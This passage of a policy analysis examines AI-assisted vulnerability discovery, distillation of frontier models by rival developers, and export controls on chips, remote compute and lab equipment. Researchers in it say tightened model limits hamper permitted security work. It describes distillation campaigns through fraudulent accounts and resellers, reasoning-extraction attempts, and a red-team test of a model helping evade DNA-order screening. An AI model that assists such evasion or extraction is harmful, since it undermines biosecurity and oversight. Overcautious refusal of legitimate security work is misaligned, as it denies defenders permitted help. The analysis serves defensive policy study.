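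*Which flaws the model helped to find.* Disclosures rose by about 128% for flaws that an automatic test can confirm, and by about 105% for flaws that can be recognized only by understanding how the software should behave, such as a missing permission check. Planted secrets, like those used by Oke and colleagues, can confirm some of the second type, but only in applications prepared for it. If a strong model finds both types about equally well, the lack of a simple verifier may protect a domain less than the argument from easy checking suggests. However, the firms' own staff could judge the model's reports, and an outside attacker would not have that help.

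The firms fixed flaws reported by outsiders as quickly as before, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But this covers only flaws that the firms had already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reports in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. The larger figure covers roughly 50 partners, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the backlog could still be large. Anthropic also explains that disclosure is deliberately delayed, usually until about 90 days after discovery.

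The number of flaws in these firms' products that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month, so attackers weren't using most of the extra flaws. Publishing more flaws did not visibly lead to more attacks, which is good news about disclosure, but this doesn't show that attacks fell. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate change. Attackers also probably developed many of the exploits they used in this period before the project began.

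Outside researchers also shifted toward other companies' code. Those who had previously searched only the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code. Firms without early access may have benefited indirectly. Some of the decline in reports at the 13 firms may have begun before the launch.

### Whether defenders can stay ahead

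Finding software flaws is now cheap enough for both attackers and defenders to do it at scale. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the maintainers, with proposed fixes. An attacker with a comparable model could run the same search and would need only one flaw that the defenders had missed.

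How many flaws remain for the attacker depends on whether the two sides' models find the same ones. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defenders' model finds 90, and the attacker's weaker model finds 80. If each finds flaws independently, the attacker's model will find about 8 of the 10 that remain. If both find the easiest flaws first, it will find none of them. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found were missed by every other leading model the firm tried. At least one of those models found each of the other five in six, which suggests a large overlap.

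But repeated searches don't seem to exhaust the flaws. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to check Firefox, and its engineer Brian Grinstead said each round left fewer and subtler bugs, but Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the number Mythos 5.1 had found in its own scans. Defenders need to search again with each stronger model, and they gain most by doing so before followers reach the same level. Fixes also protect only the users who install them, and Mosk could not observe how many did.

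Safeguards on the strongest models can slow defenders too. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work because OpenAI tightened its limits. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers told TechCrunch that such limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

### Whether biology has an equivalent

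Biology has an equivalent of early access. OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organizations for drug development and biodefense, and Anthropic has a similar program for life scientists, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither company has published a measurement like Mosk's, and one would be hard to make because biology has no public list of flaws that defenders have repaired.

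Biological threats also have no equivalent of a quick repair. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators in Europe and North America did not authorize any COVID-19 vaccine until December. Most of the time in between went to testing and production. A better model could shorten the already short design stage, but healthy people would still have to take the vaccine in trials before anyone knew that it was safe and worked.

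Slow checking therefore hinders defenders more than attackers in biology. A vaccine maker has to show that a product is safe for millions of people, while an attacker doesn't have to show anything. In software, a maintainer can test a fix in minutes and send it to every customer the same day.

Some biological defenses are easier to check. A company that makes DNA to order can have a program compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, which takes seconds and needs no laboratory. Models could weaken this defense by helping buyers disguise their orders. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra by asking it for help evading screening. An early version with OpenAI's separate filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every time. Versions with all production safeguards had refused throughout.

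Screening can stop an order, but it can't protect people once a pathogen is spreading. It also depends on every supplier taking part, because a buyer turned away by one company can try another.

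## What this means for output protection and export controls

To learn a dangerous skill by practice, a follower needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, tasks with a verifier, and chips to practice on. In biology and much of chemistry, it also needs a laboratory. Output protection and export controls each withhold some of these inputs. How much either measure slows a follower depends on how scarce the inputs it withholds are in that domain and whether the follower can get them elsewhere.

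### A starting level of skill

The quickest way to get a model to its first successes is to copy a stronger one, and American companies say their Chinese rivals do this on a large scale. Anthropic accuses three developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributes about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

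Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute.

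The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 accuses six companies and describes how they get access. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, and they send requests through cloud providers and through resellers known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also check the collected answers for tampering by the provider. The agencies name Claude Fable 5 as a source for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

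Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain part of the mismatch. Outsiders also can't check the account records behind the accusations.

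Reuters has gathered separate evidence from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It found that Chinese researchers and companies use American models to write answers and code for training their own, and that some companies have built software to automate this. The evidence supports the claim that copying is common, but it is weaker support for the agencies' claim that copying is the core of these companies' AI development. Reuters also notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities.

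China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation a neutral technique. It points out that American developers have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models and threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, National Law Review reports. Chinese officials were more flexible at meetings in Chengdu in July, telling the US Commerce Department they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but making no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Much of the dispute is about permission. Many open-weight models have licenses that allow others to train on their answers, while Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from copying Claude this way.

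### Four ways to protect answers

*Blocking hazardous topics* withholds the answers altogether. A rival can collect millions of answers from Fable and get few advanced exploits, which is one explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at writing them. But rivals can still learn general programming skill from the answers, because that is what the companies sell. Blocking also denies answers to defenders and scientists who ask the same questions for good reasons.

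*Hiding the reasoning* leaves a follower with the teacher's conclusion and a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI measured the effect for a November 2026 report, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a teacher's full reasoning and others on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The copies trained on full reasoning generally scored much higher on security benchmarks. In the small experiment on gaining administrator rights, Normann and colleagues also found that students learned much less from shortened reasoning.

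Both comparisons were made right after imitation. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defenses that look effective at that point stop working once the follower continues with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result may therefore overstate how much hiding the reasoning holds back a follower that keeps training.

Users have also tried to get closed models to reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI tests its defenses by having six attacking models try to extract that reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops some customers from editing the record of a conversation, and strengthened the separation between its models.

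*Screening accounts* limits how many answers a rival can collect. 新智元 reports that OpenAI closes thousands of linked accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. The US agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also want model companies and cloud providers to share what they find, because a rival that spreads its requests over several services may look ordinary on each one.

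Account checks work less well against conversations that rivals buy from other people, because a customer who asks ordinary questions and later sells the transcripts behaves like any other customer while the company is watching. Direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but purchased conversations are much harder to stop, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the US government already has the legal tools to pursue the resellers.

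*Altering answers* makes the copied data less useful. The US agencies recommend subtle changes to the responses that suspected copiers receive. Wrongly flagging honest customers is a serious problem. Suppose copiers hold 25,000 of a service's million accounts, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 copiers and 9,750 honest customers. A customer whose account is closed can complain, but one who receives slightly worse answers may never find out, and a wrong answer in security or medical work could cause harm.

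Altered answers should hurt followers most where they have no verifier. A follower can run a copied exploit and discard it if it fails, but a copied laboratory protocol with one wrong step looks correct until somebody tries it.

### How much delay protection buys

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their protections from September 2026. CafeF's *Anthropic và OpenAI chặn chưng cất dữ liệu* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, gives Anthropic's estimate that illicit extraction from Claude had fallen by about 90% to 99% by October. Chinese researchers told the technology site 36Kr that data they used to get in one attempt now takes up to ten attempts. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so some of the drop may be extraction that moved to channels it can't see.

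A tenfold increase in effort would be easier for Alibaba to afford than for a start-up. If an average exchange cost five cents, 16 million exchanges would cost $800,000, and ten times as many would cost $8 million, about three times what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model.

DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months and think it would grow to about nine months if every distillation channel closed. This internal estimate is third-hand, since CafeF attributes it to The Information, and it concerns general ability. If it is right, closing every channel would widen the gap by three to six months.

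Where a verifier exists, protection mostly makes the start slower. The idealized model of Rad and colleagues, in which a model's success rate p grows in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, gives an idea of how much slower. In that model, the training time needed to go from a starting success rate p₀ to 50% is proportional to

T = 2(1 − 2p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)]

A follower that starts with a 0.1% success rate needs about 3.2 times as much training as one that starts at 1%, and one that starts at 0.01% needs about 10 times as much. If a good teacher's examples would have raised the follower's success rate to 1%, losing them multiplies its practice bill by the same factor. Security tasks made up roughly $100,000 of Xiaomi's bill, so even ten times that would be about $1 million. These figures are rough, because real verifiers make mistakes and real models may not improve this smoothly.

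A follower may not need the newest closed model to get started. Normann and colleagues used an open-weight teacher, and Xiaomi distilled its own answers into an open model from Alibaba. For software attacks, protecting a closed model therefore mainly denies followers help with tasks that no open model can yet do at all, such as breaking out of a browser's sandbox. That help becomes less valuable as open models improve.

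Where answers can't easily be checked automatically, most of what a follower model can learn comes from the teacher's answers. Protecting those answers then matters more, because the follower can't make up for missing ones by practicing more. Copying is also limited by the teacher's ability. In biology, protection for now withholds help with known weapons rather than novel ones, because Anthropic rates none of its models above its threshold for novel weapons.

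To keep this advantage, companies would have to protect every model at the dangerous level, including older ones. They also can't recall answers that rivals have already collected. If a developer releases an open-weight model with the same knowledge, followers can copy that one instead.

### Access to the strongest models

A government can also control who uses a model. This keeps a rival from using the model directly or copying its answers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos. Commerce soon lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The Atlantic Council describes the episode as a brief attempt to control exports of models the way Washington already controls exports of chips.

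Since then, companies have again decided for themselves which customers to accept. Google allows its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections, and Anthropic restricts access in China and Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but as of July, according to the Atlantic Council, export law did not restrict their subsidiaries' use of AI models.

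The Atlantic Council therefore criticizes rules that name countries and companies, and draws a comparison with the spyware trade. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to control spyware exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on trade in arms and dual-use technology. Some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so sellers opened subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

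To prevent a repeat, the Atlantic Council wants AI resellers and business customers to disclose who ultimately owns them. It also wants officials to track the people behind restricted companies, screen American investment in offensive AI, and work with allied governments. Ownership checks would close the legal route through Singapore. They would do less to stop resellers from opening accounts under false identities, because those accounts already break the rules.

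Neither approach reaches open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Beijing could restrict those models, and its proposal to ban exports of tools that attack critical infrastructure might do so. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that companies that steal through distillation could face sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. According to Zhou, Washington had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation by mid-October.

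### Tasks with verifiers

Output protection also withholds practice tasks and grading from rivals. Anthropic says some rivals ask Claude to generate the tens of thousands of tasks they need for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used Claude as a verifier by having it grade answers against lists of criteria.

This grading seems small in scale. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had graded one attempt, they would have covered about six steps of a run like Xiaomi's, but the whole training of Normann and colleagues' small model about six times over. DeepSeek may have used the grades to train a cheaper judge of its own, which would inherit Claude's mistakes.

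A follower model can practice software attacks with little help from Claude as a judge, because OSS-Fuzz supplies confirmed bugs and Xiaomi has published about 1,000 security tasks with their checks. Governments could discourage developers from publishing more such tasks, but defenders also use them to train models that find and fix flaws. Withdrawing material that people have already downloaded would achieve little.

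In fields such as medicine and law, a program can't check most answers, so follower developers lose more when they can't use the teacher model as a judge. CafeF reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are hiring specialists in medicine, law, finance and manufacturing to write questions and training data. Human experts can replace some of the teacher's judgment, but they are slower and more expensive.

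Persuasion depends on a different kind of data, records of how conversations changed real people's opinions. AISI keeps its transcripts private, but the low cost of Hackenburg and colleagues' data suggests that a company could afford to run its own study.

### Computing power

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Many Chinese developers responded by renting the same chips in foreign data centers, particularly in Southeast Asia. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using remote access to avoid existing limits.

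The main condition of the BIS rule on remote access is that a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure of the chips' rated speed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another listed country. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to TechCrunch's calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

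Data centers that share a workload count together, so dividing a training run among several small centers doesn't avoid the rule. It also covers chips already installed in a foreign center if the center later uses them for restricted customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a license is required when someone else rents the chips to train models for restricted companies. Centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

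A limit of 750 chips affects some kinds of training much more than others. Xiaomi hasn't published what the base model for MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost, to set against the $2.6 million it spent on reinforcement learning, but its description allows an estimate. The model uses 42 billion of its parameters for each token, and it learned from 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total is

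6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate assumes that a large run achieves 40% of an H100's maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that each chip costs $2 an hour. For comparison, California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the leading companies' largest runs presumably exceed that.

| Training | Chip-hours | Cost | Time on 750 H100 chips |
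|---|---|---|---|
| Security share of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning (4%) | 52,000 | $0.1 million | 3 days |
| All of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning | 1.3 million | $2.6 million | 10 weeks |
| Xiaomi's base model | 5.2 million | $10.5 million | 10 months |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 69 million | $139 million | More than 10 years |

These figures leave out failed experiments, staff, data and the training that Xiaomi did between the base model and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi may also have used other chips or paid a different price. But the differences between the rows are large enough that even sizable errors would not change the comparison. Within the limit, a follower with a good base model could practice attacks on software but could not train a model of the leaders' size in any useful time.

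Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. But training on the extracted answers takes few of them. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained a generous 10,000 tokens, a model the size of MiMo-V2.6-Pro could train on all of them with about 4 × 10²² operations, or 0.5% of the estimated training compute of its base model. Chip controls limit distillation mainly by making it harder to build a large base model that can learn from the answers.

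### Whether chip controls still work

Chinese companies say the export controls hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that less access to advanced chips could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data center expansion. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance.

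The rule targets a large part of China's supply of AI computing power. The consultancy Hutong Research estimates that foreign data centers provide about 30% of what is available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at nearly a quarter and attributes a further fifth to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The same article predicts that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai will suffer most, because larger companies have other income and stockpiles of chips.

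Chinese-made chips can't yet replace the chips that export controls restrict. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia and that limits on chipmaking equipment make mass production more expensive. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei will produce only about 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

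Skeptics point to what Chinese companies have achieved despite the controls. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a few days after the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that early assessments put the model level with Claude Opus 4.8. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that Chinese start-ups compensate for fewer chips with more efficient designs, such as models that use only part of their parameters for each token.

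More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have also reached China illegally, according to SemiAnalysis data in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). That is 750,000 to a million chips if each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If that works, the controls will matter less.

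None of this evidence tests the November rule yet. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 before the rule took effect, and in later tests the model was far behind the leaders at attacking software. Smuggling shows the older controls leaked, but it also suggests Chinese companies couldn't legally buy all the chips they wanted. Efficient methods help only partly, because the leaders can adopt the published ones and run them on more chips. The controls probably do slow the training of large general models, where the companies report delays.

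Training a specialized skill, by contrast, seems to depend less on advanced chips. According to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, founder of the Chinese company Inspired AI, told AFP that even companies training their own specialized models don't need very high-end computing power. The estimate for Xiaomi's security practice is consistent with his claim. Chip controls should therefore limit the quality of a follower's base model much more than its ability to practice an attack skill.

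The two types of restriction also reinforce each other, because a follower without a teacher's examples needs more practice, and practice takes chips. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen told AFP that chip limits and protections against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. Over a longer period, they give Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic chips. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the Chinese telecom analyst Xiang Ligang expects the gap between the top models to persist, and China to compete on affordable models for widespread use.

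The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still revise the rule.

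### Laboratory access

When checking success requires an experiment, a government can restrict the equipment. BIS's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) restricts two types of instrument. The first is advanced flow cytometers, which measure many features of individual cells as they pass through one at a time, along with machines that sort cells in this way. The second is certain machines that separate a mixture of proteins and weigh the molecules, and are designed to analyze whole proteins without first cutting them into pieces.

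BIS says it issued the rule because the instruments can generate large, detailed biological datasets, which researchers can analyze for patterns in how molecules and cells work. Followers could train soft verifiers on such datasets, so the rule restricts their means of building an automatic check where none exists.

BIS's controls on the instruments took effect on January 16, 2025, as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency considers comments. BIS moved the instruments from a lightly controlled category into a new one and accepted comments until March 17, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025).

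The rule would probably have a limited effect on followers. Laboratories already own many such instruments, and developers can train predictors on published measurements, as Istrate and colleagues did with gene data. A developer can also pay another laboratory to run the tests. The rule would matter most to someone who needed large amounts of new data on a topic that public datasets don't cover.

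Screening DNA orders can stop a buyer from obtaining material for a weapon, even after a model has learned the dangerous skill. It does little to stop a follower from training, because a developer who practices on harmless proteins would order harmless DNA. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework asked researchers with government funding to buy from suppliers that screen, and a May 2025 executive order told officials to revise it. A funding condition like this doesn't bind private buyers who take no federal money.

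Automated laboratories could check their customers too. Ginkgo's cloud laboratory publishes a price list for AI agents, so a customer may never speak to its staff. A laboratory could confirm who owns the account, screen the materials in each order, and ask about the purpose of unusually large projects. A training step the size of Xiaomi's would take an order of about 25,000 samples, costing nearly $1 million, which is much easier to notice than a few days of computing. A small order from a skilled buyer with a plausible purpose would be harder to recognize, and laboratories in other countries might not check at all.

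The Chemical Weapons Convention, an older international treaty, restricts and monitors trade in listed chemicals that people can use to make weapons. This limits what someone can make with a model's advice, but a model can practice calculations about molecules without any chemicals.

### Matching measures to inputs

The table treats known and novel biological threats separately because a teacher can supply much more of what a follower needs for known ones.

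| Domain | Scarcest input | Measure that targets it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploits | Starting skill on the hardest attacks | Blocked topics, hidden reasoning and account checks | Moderate for a delay. Companies measured the effects themselves, and further training can undo some defenses. |
| AI engineering and general ability | Computing power | Controls on chips and remote access | Moderate. Chinese companies report delays, but many restricted chips got through and the newest rule is untested. |
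| Persuasion | Records of how real people responded | Keeping those records private | Weak. The records are useful for training, but a developer can afford to collect its own. |
| Chemistry | Real reactions, with the materials and skill to run them | Controls on listed chemicals and checks on buyers | Weak as a limit on training. The controls target what people make. |
| Biology, known threats | A teacher's answers, then practical skill | Blocked topics in every model at the dangerous level | Moderate that blocking withholds knowledge. Weak on how much real-world harm it prevents. |
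| Biology, novel threats | New laboratory results | Controls on instruments, DNA screening and customer checks | Weak. The case rests on the cost and visibility of experiments, with no measured effect on followers. |
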